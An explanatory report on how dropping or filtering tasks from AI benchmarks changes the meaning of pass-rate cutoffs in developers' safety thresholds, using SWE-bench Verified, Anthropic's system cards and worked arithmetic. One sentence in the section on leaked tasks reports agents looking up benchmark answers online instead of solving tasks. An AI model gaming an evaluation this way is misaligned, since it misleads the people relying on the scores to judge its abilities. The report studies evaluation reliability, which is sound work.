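# Keeping capability thresholds meaningful when benchmarks are reduced or filtered

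## Benchmarks, cutoffs and the reasons for dropping tasks

A benchmark for AI systems is a list of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a system has passed each one. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress, and some also use them in safety decisions. Before releasing a system, these developers compare its score with a percentage they chose beforehand, and treat a higher score as a sign that the system may have a dangerous ability. This comparison depends on the system facing the same tasks that the developer used to choose the percentage. But evaluators sometimes drop tasks to save money, remove broken ones or concentrate on difficult work, and the same percentage on the remaining tasks can then represent a different level of ability.

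SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, shows how a benchmark works. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) on the code-hosting site GitHub, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The research institute Epoch AI runs a version of the test and describes the procedure in *SWE-bench Verified*. The system being tested receives the project's code and the text of the issue, and edits the code. Evaluators then run unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The system passes the task if the tests succeed. A conceptually correct change may still fail because the system renamed a function that the tests call.

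The pass rate is the share of tasks that a system solves. The researcher Franck Ndzomga studied how far evaluators can shrink such tests, and Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, writes the pass rate of system i on m tasks as a plain average:

pass rate of i = (X_i1 + X_i2 + ... + X_im) / m

Here X_ij is 1 if system i solved task j and 0 if it did not. If a system attempts each task several times, X_ij is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that systems carry out by typing commands, each system makes five attempts per task, so three successes count as 0.6. Every task carries the same weight, whether a human would need ten minutes or a day for it. On a benchmark of 200 tasks with one attempt each, a pass rate of 70% means that the system solved 140 tasks, but it doesn't show which ones.

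Scores can differ widely even on identical tasks. Most of the systems in question are agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and rules for trying again. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents, reports results for a 50-task test on its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its high reasoning setting, solved 72% of the tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another. A pass rate therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model and the tasks.

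### Capability thresholds and cutoffs

A capability threshold describes in words an ability that triggers a duty. Developers usually write such thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that this version defined levels of capability and the protective measures each level would require. Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before a system reached the next level. Such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

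One of the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers the automation of research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

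Neither threshold contains a pass rate. To use a benchmark with either one, an evaluator needs a cutoff, the pass rate on that benchmark that counts as evidence for or against the threshold. Somebody has to judge, for instance, that a system able to do a research engineer's work would solve at least 70% of a particular set of 200 tasks. A score below the cutoff then supports a rule-out, the claim that the system lacks the ability. The wording of a policy does not determine the cutoff. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the benchmark to the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, by describing autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy. That description includes no pass rate for the "Medium" level.

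Developers can also decide whether a system has reached a threshold without using a cutoff. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will settle the question. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic reported that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. On November 10, 2026, the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the current threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this determination on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

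Outside reviewers may read the same words differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) five days before that announcement. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pass rate would not have ended that disagreement, since it is one piece of evidence among several and helps only if the people weighing it know what level of ability it represents.

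### Why evaluators drop tasks

The most obvious reason for dropping tasks is cost. An agent may work on one task for a long time, and every step uses paid computation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts, or single attempts by an agent at a task, across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Ndzomga points out that this covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run for each combination of scaffold and model. The money therefore paid for very few of the repeated runs that show how much a score varies by chance.

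A run of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks on the leaderboard cost a median of $163, or $3.26 a task. Ndzomga reports a range from $0.08 a task for the cheapest agent to $32 for the most expensive. At the median price, one run of a 200-task benchmark would cost about $650, and five runs about $3,260. At the highest price, one run would cost $6,400 and five runs $32,000, which is most of the budget of the entire leaderboard. These figures are access fees for 2025 models, and the HAL team calculates them without the discount for reusing stored text, so an evaluator may pay less. The 50 tasks are a subset of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and running all 500 would cost about $1,630 at the median price.

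A large developer can easily afford such sums, but they are harder to pay for independent researchers and small laboratories, who are best placed to check a developer's claims. A benchmark can also take weeks if the tasks run one after another, and Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours only by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. The full SWE-bench Verified takes up 130 gigabytes of storage, compared with 5 for a 50-task version, according to *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, a page in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope.

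Evaluators also drop tasks that every current system passes, because these cost money to run and don't help separate stronger systems from weaker ones. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how benchmarks saturate as systems improve, until most of their tasks are too easy to tell current models apart. One of their examples is RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether language models produce toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish several versions of OpenAI's GPT models, yet safety researchers still used it widely after 2024. Removing the easy tasks loses almost no information for ranking systems, but anyone applying a cutoff has to be more careful, because the developer chose the percentage when those tasks were part of the total.

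Evaluators remove faulty and leaked tasks because their results are weak evidence of ability, however hard or easy the tasks look. A faulty task may have tests that reject a correct solution, or it may need a network connection that the evaluator's machines do not allow. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its infrastructure. A system can pass a leaked task without the ability the task was meant to test, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data or an agent may find them during the test. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task.

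The last common reason for dropping tasks is that they have little bearing on the risk being assessed. The software developers OpenAI hired to review SWE-bench also estimated how long each repair would take. OpenAI released these estimates and counts 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as fixes of less than 15 minutes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system could replace research engineers may see little point in testing such short repairs. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the document on testing that accompanied the model, lists a "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified among the company's evaluations for autonomous AI research and development.

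The reason for dropping tasks affects what an evaluator can expect of the smaller set. An evaluator who drops tasks to save money still wants the old measurement, and hopes that the remaining tasks resemble the dropped ones. But if the aim is to keep only the work relevant to a risk, the evaluator wants a different measurement and has no reason to expect the old percentage to carry over.

### Kinds of reduction

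Six ways of reducing a benchmark cover most of what evaluators do:

- In a random sample, the evaluator draws tasks by lot, so that each task on the full benchmark has the same chance of staying.
- In a sample stratified by difficulty, the evaluator first sorts the tasks into bands from easy to hard and then draws some from every band.
- A hard-only filter keeps the tasks that take humans longest or that earlier systems passed least often.
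- A mid-range filter keeps the tasks that earlier systems passed at intermediate rates, typically between 30 and 70%.
- A filter on what chosen models fail keeps only the tasks that one or more particular models could not solve, which ties the new set to the weaknesses of those models.
- A quality filter removes tasks that are ambiguous, badly graded, leaked or impossible to run, whatever their difficulty.

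Evaluators often drop tasks for more than one reason. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified applies a quality filter: human reviewers screened tasks for vague descriptions and unsuitable tests, and kept 500. Anthropic's hard subset then filters those 500 by difficulty. The maintainers of SWE-bench chose 300 tasks for SWE-bench Lite to lower the cost. They aimed to preserve the original spread of difficulty, as a stratified sample would, but they also favoured self-contained bug fixes, so Lite tests a different mix of work from the full benchmark.

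The name of a reduced benchmark is a poor guide to how its tasks were chosen. The HAL leaderboard's team describes the 50 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified Mini* as a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, while EvalScope says they were carefully selected to keep the full set's distribution of performance, test pass rates and difficulty. The difference matters because a random draw of 50 may contain too many hard or easy tasks, which matching on difficulty guards against. An evaluator who inherits such a set should obtain the list of tasks and compare it with the full benchmark before trusting either description.

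### Ability and difficulty

Several of these methods sort tasks by difficulty. The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of systems that pass a task, which Jiang and colleagues use in their analysis of two large question sets. This share is easy to compute, but it depends on which systems were tested. If one in five models solved a task in 2023, all the leading models might solve the same task three years later.

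Educational testers had the same problem with pupils and exams, and developed item response theory to deal with it. Its statistical models give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. Analysts can't observe these numbers directly, so they look for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. A system that passes tasks most others fail receives a high ability, and a task that only the most able systems pass receives a high difficulty.

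The simplest of these models carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the Rasch model, the chance that a system passes a task is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the two numbers matters. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is a matter of convention. The model makes two strong assumptions: that a single number can summarise a system's ability across the whole benchmark, and that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. More elaborate models relax them at the price of needing more data.

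Under the formula, a system's chance of passing a task rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve, from near 0% when its ability is far below the task's difficulty to near 100% when it is far above. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

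## Stating what the original cutoff claims

The people who chose a 50% cutoff may not have meant it as a point on this ability scale. Before dropping any tasks, an evaluator should write down what those people took a score of 50% to show about a system. The percentage has four common meanings, and a reduction that is harmless under one can make the cutoff useless under another.

### Four meanings of 50%

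In the simplest reading, the cutoff is an average success rate over a larger body of work that the benchmark samples, such as all the bug reports in a group of software projects. A system at 50% would solve about half of that work. A random sample of the benchmark still represents the same work, so the cutoff stays at 50% and only the margin of error grows. A stratified sample also works if it keeps each difficulty band's share of the total, or if the evaluator weights the bands to restore those shares. Keeping only the hard tasks doesn't work, because they represent a different body of work.

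The percentage may instead mark a level of ability, in which case any set of tasks that measures the same ability will do. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of -1 in the Rasch model and the other half a difficulty of 1. A system with an ability of 0 passes 73% of the easier half and 27% of the harder half, which averages to 50%. If the evaluator keeps only the harder half, the same system scores 27%. The evaluator can still use the reduced benchmark by recalibrating the cutoff to 27%, which marks the same ability as the old 50%. Recalibrating doesn't work if the harder tasks also call for different skills, since they then measure a different ability.

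Third, reaching the cutoff may mean that the system reliably completes most tasks of one kind. This depends on both how often the system passes each task and how many tasks it passes that often, which an average can't separate. On 40 tasks, a system that always passes 20 and never passes the rest averages 50%, but so does a system that passes every task in half of its attempts and can't do any of them reliably. To check the claim, an evaluator needs per-task results from repeated runs. A random sample of the relevant tasks preserves the claim, and dropping tasks of other kinds may even bring the benchmark closer to it. A mid-range filter is a bad choice here because it removes the tasks that earlier systems almost always passed, which are probably the ones a new system does most reliably.

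Finally, the cutoff may be the score of human experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a virology test by the organisation SecureBio on which experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic considers the cutoff reached when a model matches that average, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. If the experts' answers to the remaining questions are available, an evaluator can shorten such a test in any way, even by difficulty, and use the experts' average on those questions as the new cutoff. If only the overall average is available, a random sample of the questions is the safest choice.

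Another test in the same document shows how a comparison with experts can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on a set of creative biology questions, while biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of them. Readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the choice of subset without knowing how hard those questions were. Anthropic treats the test as only a weak signal.

### Ruling out a capability or declaring it reached

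The evaluator should also record what a score above or below the cutoff implies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a set of small AI research tasks with a cutoff of 0.6 on a weighted average. Anthropic is confident that a model scoring below 0.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Scores above it "would require closer scrutiny", so they don't establish that a model has the ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0.604, but Anthropic still concluded that it could not do the job, partly because none of the 18 employees it surveyed thought it could.

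Some evaluations have a separate cutoff for each purpose. On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic rules out the capability below 50%, treats it as present above 80%, and investigates further in between. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the influenza task and 0.9 on the SARS coronavirus task.

Which mistakes a reduction can cause depends on what the cutoff is for. If the remaining tasks are harder, every system scores lower. An unchanged rule-out cutoff will then clear some systems that the full benchmark would not have, and an unchanged cutoff for declaring a capability reached will be harder to meet. Removing hard tasks has the opposite effects. In the running example of 200 tasks, the 70% cutoff is a rule-out, so the evaluator should record that purpose and worry most about a reduction that lowers scores.

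### Anthropic's checkpoint on hard coding tasks

Real cutoffs often mix these meanings. Anthropic's "checkpoint" on the way to its higher thresholds for automated research was the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. According to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 document, a model must reliably complete a majority of the tasks that would take an entry-level Anthropic engineer that long. The evidence comes from the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, which contains tasks estimated to take over 1 hour. A model reaches the cutoff if its pass rate, averaged over 10 runs, is above 50%.

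The checkpoint describes reliable completion of one kind of task, but the evaluation measures an average over a somewhat different kind. Tasks of between one and two hours qualify for the subset but are too short for the checkpoint. If they are also easier, a model can reach 50% with less ability than the checkpoint requires. This is tolerable when ruling out that a model has reached the checkpoint, because a model that fails half of a set that includes some shorter tasks probably can't do most of the longer ones. It would be a serious weakness if a score above 50% were used to show that a model had reached the checkpoint. All the tasks are also repairs to Python projects, which is a narrow selection from "a wide range" of software engineering.

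The set of tasks also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, describes 42 "valid" tasks. By September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, the set had 45. Anthropic kept the cutoff at 50%, so a model now had to pass more than 22.5 tasks on average instead of more than 21. The September document still defines the cutoff in terms of "these 42 problems", although the score is out of 45. The section on the evaluation doesn't explain the three additions.

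| Model | Tasks in the set | Average number passed | Pass rate | Pass rate on the original 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 15.4 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 16.6 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42 | 18.4 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 20.4 | 45.3% | 41.4 to 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 21 | 46.7% | 42.9 to 50.0% |

If the 45 tasks include all of the original 42, the change could not have affected the verdict on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model passed 20.4 of the 45 tasks on average, and the three new tasks contributed between 0 and 3 of those passes. It therefore passed between 17.4 and 20.4 of the original 42, or 41.4 to 48.6%, which puts it below the 50% cutoff on either set. The same method gives bounds for any reduction, but they are this narrow only when few tasks change.

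The comparison between models is less certain than the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1 (45.3% against 43.8%), but its score includes three new tasks. If it passed those in more than two thirds of its attempts, it passed fewer than 18.4 of the original 42 on average, and so did worse than Claude Opus 4.1 on the tasks both models faced.

Anthropic's November *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects the number of problems in the sentence to 45 and reports that the model solved 21 of them. On the original 42, it would have passed between 18 and 21. Since 21 of 42 is exactly 50% and the cutoff requires more than 50%, the verdict again stays the same. However, Anthropic had given earlier scores to one decimal place, so 21 may be a rounded figure. If the true average was 21.3, the model could have crossed the cutoff on the old set by failing all three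 new tasks every time. Only the results for each task could show whether it did.

Those results would also show how reliable the model was. Suppose "reliably" means nine runs out of ten. A model that passed 23 of the 45 tasks at that rate and always failed the other 22 would average 20.7. It would miss the cutoff despite reliably completing a majority of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 21, so it could have reliably completed a majority, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 20.4 is too low.

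### What became of the checkpoint

Anthropic stopped relying on the score before any of these models had crossed the cutoff. In September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 45.3%, Anthropic wrote of the checkpoint that its models were "arguably at this point". The checkpoint called for a set of security measures called the ASL-3 Security Standard and for better-developed accounts of how more capable models might cause harm. Anthropic said it had met the standard and significantly developed the accounts. It therefore made little practical difference whether a model scored 45% or 55% on the hard subset.

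A second evaluation had already given the opposite result. In May, Anthropic also used a METR task in which the model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Success in fewer than 20% of trials would have helped rule out the ability to do 2-to-8-hour tasks, but Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (32.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (27.6%). Anthropic declared the evaluation saturated and no longer valid for a rule-out. The September list of checkpoint evaluations contains only the hard subset.

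In February 2026, Anthropic still listed the hard subset for Claude Opus 4.6 but declared the checkpoint's requirements fulfilled. It also reported that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations of AI research ability, and said it would probably discontinue them. The table of research tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, omits the hard subset. It includes only tasks without a maximum score and the one other task that still separated recent models. Anthropic considered the whole suite "no longer critical" for decisions about its thresholds. A more careful conversion from 42 to 45 tasks would not have kept the evaluation in use, since the duties attached to it were already in force and Anthropic had turned its attention to harder thresholds.

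### Cutoffs by difficulty tier

An evaluator can avoid some of the trouble with averages by scoring easy and hard tasks separately. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the AI security company Irregular describes how it does this. It sorts its evaluations into difficulty levels, runs each one several times and plots the success rate at every level. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero as the tasks get harder. Irregular picks a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the system's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate.

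Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example form five tiers of 40, and a system passes 40, 40, 38, 20 and 2 tasks, from the easiest tier to the hardest. It passes 140 in total, which is exactly the 70% cutoff. Its success rate falls from 50% in the fourth tier to 5% in the fifth, so the curve crosses 10% between them. If the evaluator drops the easiest tier, the overall pass rate falls to 100 out of 160, or 62.5%, but the curve still crosses 10% at the same point.

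This makes a tiered cutoff well suited to a hard-only filter, as long as the tiers on both sides of the crossing point remain intact. It works less well when tasks are removed across all tiers. If the hardest tier has 40 tasks, a system needs four passes to reach 10%, but if the tier is cut to 10 tasks it needs only one, so a single lucky attempt could raise its capability level.

Anthropic has applied a similar idea within single tasks, using hours of human work as the scale. In one task, a model must speed up a piece of machine-learning code. In the Claude Sonnet 5 document, Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour of human effort, a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40. Claude Sonnet 5's best result was about 285-fold, which falls between the 8-hour and 40-hour cutoffs. Dropping other tasks can't change these cutoffs, although the conclusion then depends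 on fewer kinds of work.

### The pass mark for a single task

Many evaluations, unlike the unit tests of SWE-bench, produce a graded result, so somebody has to choose the grade that counts as a pass. In the METR task, Anthropic graded each program by its F1 score, which combines the share of the duplicates that the program found with the share of its finds that were correct. The pass mark was 80%. Claude Opus 4's median score was 76.2%, so with a pass mark of 75%, at least half of its trials would have passed instead of a third.

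Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, measured this effect on 77 everyday digital tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. An AI judge grades each part of an agent's work from 1 to 5, and the weighted average becomes a percentage. A task counts as passed at 85% or more if no part scores below 3. The team recalculated the results of 1,463 runs, one per task for each of 19 combinations of agent and model, with other pass marks:

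| Pass mark | Share of runs that pass | Combinations with a pass rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 11 of 19 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 2 of 19 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 0 of 19 |

The agents' work was identical in all three rows. The ranking of the combinations hardly changed between pass marks of 75% and 85% (the rank correlation was 0.97), so the choice of pass mark makes little difference when picking the best agent, but it decides the outcome when applying a 50% cutoff. The date of grading matters too, because the judge checks claims against live web pages. When Huang and colleagues graded the same saved work again 30 days later, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 61.42%.

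How repeated attempts are scored can have an equally large effect. On the creative biology questions, Anthropic reported a mean score of 0.45 for Claude Opus 4, but 0.81 when it counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. It preferred the mean because a would-be attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. When a user can check the answers, as a programmer can by running tests, the best attempt may be more relevant. The record for the 200 tasks should therefore include the pass mark, the number of attempts and how their scores are combined, and an evaluator who runs fewer tasks should keep all three the same.

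## How removing tasks moves a cutoff

Dropping tasks can change a system's score even if the pass mark and the number of attempts stay fixed. How much the score changes depends on which tasks are dropped and how well the system does on them, and can mostly be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The pass rate as a weighted average

Sort the tasks of a benchmark into groups, for instance by difficulty. Since every task carries the same weight, the pass rate on the full benchmark is the average of the groups' pass rates, weighted by group size:

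full pass rate = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + ... + w_k p_k

Here p_1 is the system's pass rate in group 1 and w_1 is that group's share of all the tasks. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for every system and every way of sorting the tasks into groups. When an evaluator drops whole groups, the pass rates p of the remaining groups stay the same and only the weights change.

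Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example consist of 100 easy, 60 medium and 40 hard ones, and the cutoff is still 70%. Model A passes 95 of the easy tasks, 36 of the medium and 9 of the hard. Its pass rates in the three groups are 95%, 60% and 22.5%, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its full pass rate is 47.5 + 18 + 4.5 = 70%. The same results give very different scores on reduced benchmarks:

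| Tasks kept | Number of tasks | Passed by model A | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Medium and hard | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Hard only | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Easy and medium | 160 | 131 | 81.9% |

Real benchmarks behave the same way. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports the pass rates of 30 leading submissions on SWE-bench Verified, with tasks grouped by OpenAI's estimates of repair time. It lists tasks with overspecified tests (tests stricter than the issue text justifies) separately from the rest. With both kinds of task combined, the mean pass rate is about 86% on the 194 shortest repairs, 72% on the 261 that take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 38% on the 45 longer ones. The weighted average is 74%, and it would fall to 67% without the shortest repairs. Anthropic's hard subset comes from the longest group, so its 50% cutoff is much harder to reach than 50%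 on the full benchmark would be.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) picked one language model for each of 22 question sets and scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. The model's average on a subset was often far from its result on the whole set.

How far a score moves depends on how much the mix of tasks changes and how steeply the system's success falls with difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make this precise. They place every task on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and prove a limit on how much a change of mix can distort the gap between two models. The same argument limits the change in a single model's score:

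change in score ≤ L × W

L is the steepest rate at which the model's pass rate changes along the scale. W is the average distance the tasks would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. For example, suppose easy tasks are at 0, medium ones at 0.5 and hard ones at 1. Model A's pass rate falls fastest between medium and hard, by 37.5 points over half the scale, so L is 0.75. Dropping the easy tasks raises the average difficulty from 0.35 to 0.70, so W is 0.35. The score can change by at most L × W, or 26.25 points, and it actually falls by 25. A model that did almost as well on hard tasks as on easy ones would have a small L, and its score would change very little.

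Sun and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of the tasks in 25 popular benchmarks. In 10 of them, the tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. They don't regard an uneven mix as a fault if it suits the purpose of the test. If someone applies a cutoff to a reduced benchmark, its tasks should have the same mix of difficulties as the full benchmark, whether or not that mix is even.

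### Late and early alarms

Suppose the evaluator drops the 100 easy tasks and keeps the cutoff at 70%. A model now has to pass 70 of the 100 medium and hard tasks to reach it. Model A passes only 45 of these but 95 of the easy tasks, so a model that passes 70 would probably pass at least 95 of the easy tasks too. On the full benchmark it would then pass between 165 and 170 tasks, or about 83 to 85%. Models that score between 70% and roughly 83% on the full benchmark therefore now fall below the cutoff. Because the cutoff is a rule-out, the evaluator would wrongly clear them all.

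A gap of 13 points can mean a long delay. On Anthropic's hard subset, the score of the company's best model rose by about 7 points between May and November 2025. At that pace, gaining another 13 points would take most of a year. Progress on another benchmark could be much faster or slower, but a developer that didn't adjust its cutoff might well release several models before one reached it.

Dropping the 40 hard tasks causes the opposite error. A model reaches 70% of the remaining 160 tasks by passing 112. If it also passed 2 of the hard tasks, its full score would be 114 out of 200, or 57%. Even if it passed 9 hard tasks, as model A did, it would reach only 60.5%. Models therefore reach the cutoff too early, and the developer may pay for security measures or delay a release because of a model that would have scored below the cutoff on the full benchmark.

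A benchmark without hard tasks hides progress on hard work, so the early alarm it causes is not necessarily the safer mistake. If model A learned to pass all 40 hard tasks and otherwise stayed the same, its full score would rise from 70% to 85.5%, but its score on the other 160 tasks would stay at 81.9%. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that when a benchmark has no tasks in some range of difficulty, a model can improve throughout that range and no number of repeated runs will reveal it.

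When both the easy and the hard tasks are removed, the errors partly cancel. Model A scores 60% on the 60 medium tasks alone, which is closer to 70% than its score when only the easy tasks are removed. How much the errors cancel depends on how many tasks each group had, so the evaluator still has to calculate it.

### Why no single conversion is exact

The obvious repair is to recalibrate the cutoff. Model A is exactly at the old cutoff and scores 45% without the easy tasks, so 45% could be the new one. But model B, which also passes 140 of the 200 tasks, shows the difficulty:

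| Model | Easy (of 100) | Medium (of 60) | Hard (of 40) | Full benchmark | Without easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 36 | 9 | 70% | 45% |
| B | 88 | 36 | 16 | 70% | 52% |

Model B makes more mistakes on easy tasks than the other model and does better on hard ones. The two models score the same on the full benchmark but seven points apart on the reduced one. If the evaluator sets the new cutoff at 45%, a model that passes 88 easy tasks, as B does, and 45 of the others reaches it with a full-benchmark score of only 66.5%. If the evaluator sets it at 52%, a model that passes 95 easy tasks and 51 of the others falls below it despite a full-benchmark score of 73%. A cutoff between 45% and 52% allows smaller errors of both kinds. For a rule-out, 45% is the better choice because clearing a capable model is the worse mistake.

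Real systems differ in this way too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports pairs of language models with similar overall accuracy but clearly different results by category. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an extreme case among coding agents. Its 642 tasks include a "Hard" split of 51. OpenAI's Astra solved 46 of the hard tasks and Google's Gemini solved 30, but they tied on the other 591. Their scores therefore differ by 2.5 percentage points on the full benchmark and 31 on the hard split. The benchmark's creators chose the split partly by looking at which tasks models failed, so their selection partly caused failures to concentrate there. Filtering tasks by earlier failures has the same effect.

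Ndzomga gives a formula that separates what a conversion can correct from what it can't. In the appendix to his study of smaller benchmarks, Ndzomga writes the relation between the two scores as

full score = slope × subset score + shift + residual

The slope and the shift are the same for all systems, while each system has its own residual. In the running example without the easy tasks, the weighted average shows where the three terms come from:

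full score = 0.5 × subset score + 0.5 × pass rate on the easy tasks

If every model had the same pass rate on the easy tasks, the conversion would be exact, with a slope of 0.5 and a shift of half that pass rate. Models A and B average 91.5% on the easy tasks, so the shift is 45.75 points, and the formula predicts a full score of 68.25% for A and 71.75% for B. Both actually score 70%, so A's residual is +1.75 points and B's is -1.75.

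With more reference models, an analyst can fit the slope and shift to the data. If models that do well on the kept tasks also tend to do well on the easy ones, the fitted slope will be steeper than 0.5 and the residuals will shrink. The remaining residual is the part of a model's performance on the dropped tasks that its score on the kept ones doesn't predict. Recalibrating changes only the slope and shift, so it can't remove this residual, and neither can running the kept tasks more often. Ndzomga notes that a new scaffold may also change the slope and shift.

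The formula also explains why a reduced benchmark can rank systems well and still be unsafe to use with the old cutoff. As long as the slope is positive, multiplying every score by it and adding the same shift leaves the order unchanged. Only the residuals can make two systems swap places, and they matter little when the systems are far apart. When Ndzomga predicted results for agents whose scaffold was missing from the data used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods achieved a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full benchmark (1 would be an identical order) but explained only 65% of the variation in full scores. Ndzomga calls his own reduction method inappropriate for claims about absolute capability.

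Even a subset chosen to reproduce a benchmark's full scores can put a system on the wrong side of a cutoff. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task version of a larger benchmark, built by repeatedly adding the task that best reproduced the full score. Across 24 sets of results, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.99, but scores differed by 2.3 points on average and by as much as 9.8. An error of 9.8 points could put a system with a full score of 75% at about 65% on the subset, below a 70% cutoff.

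### Bounds that need no model

An evaluator who distrusts every conversion can still put bounds on the full score, as with Anthropic's original 42 tasks. Let k be the share of tasks kept and s the score on them. Since the system might fail or pass all of the dropped tasks,

k × s ≤ full score ≤ k × s + (1 - k)

With half of the tasks kept, the full score is at least s/2 and at most s/2 + 50%. A subset score below 40% therefore guarantees a full score below 70%, even if the system would have passed every dropped task. No subset score guarantees that the system reaches 70%, because a perfect result on half the tasks secures only 50% of the total. The same calculation for other reductions of the 200 tasks gives:

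| Tasks kept | Full score must be below 70% if the subset score is | Full score must be at least 70% if the subset score is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 medium and hard | below 40% | (never guaranteed) |
| 40 hard | (never guaranteed) | (never guaranteed) |
| 160 easy and medium | below 62.5% | 87.5% or above |

In the middle row, a system that fails all 40 hard tasks could still pass the other 160 and score 80% on the full benchmark. An evaluator who runs only a small hard subset therefore has to assume something about the remaining tasks to rule anything out.

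Economists use the same reasoning for surveys in which some people don't answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that the data determine every term of the weighted average except the result among people who didn't answer. If that result could be anything from 0 to 100%, the range of possible totals is as wide as the missing share, and collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't narrow it. If a benchmark is cut in half, the bounds on the full score stay 50 points apart however many times the evaluator repeats the remaining tasks.

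Many researchers avoid such wide bounds by assuming that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing does not depend on what it would have been. An evaluator who leaves the cutoff at 70% after dropping tasks relies on this assumption, usually without stating it. The assumption is reasonable if the remaining tasks are a random sample, but false after a difficulty filter, which drops tasks for being unusually easy or hard.

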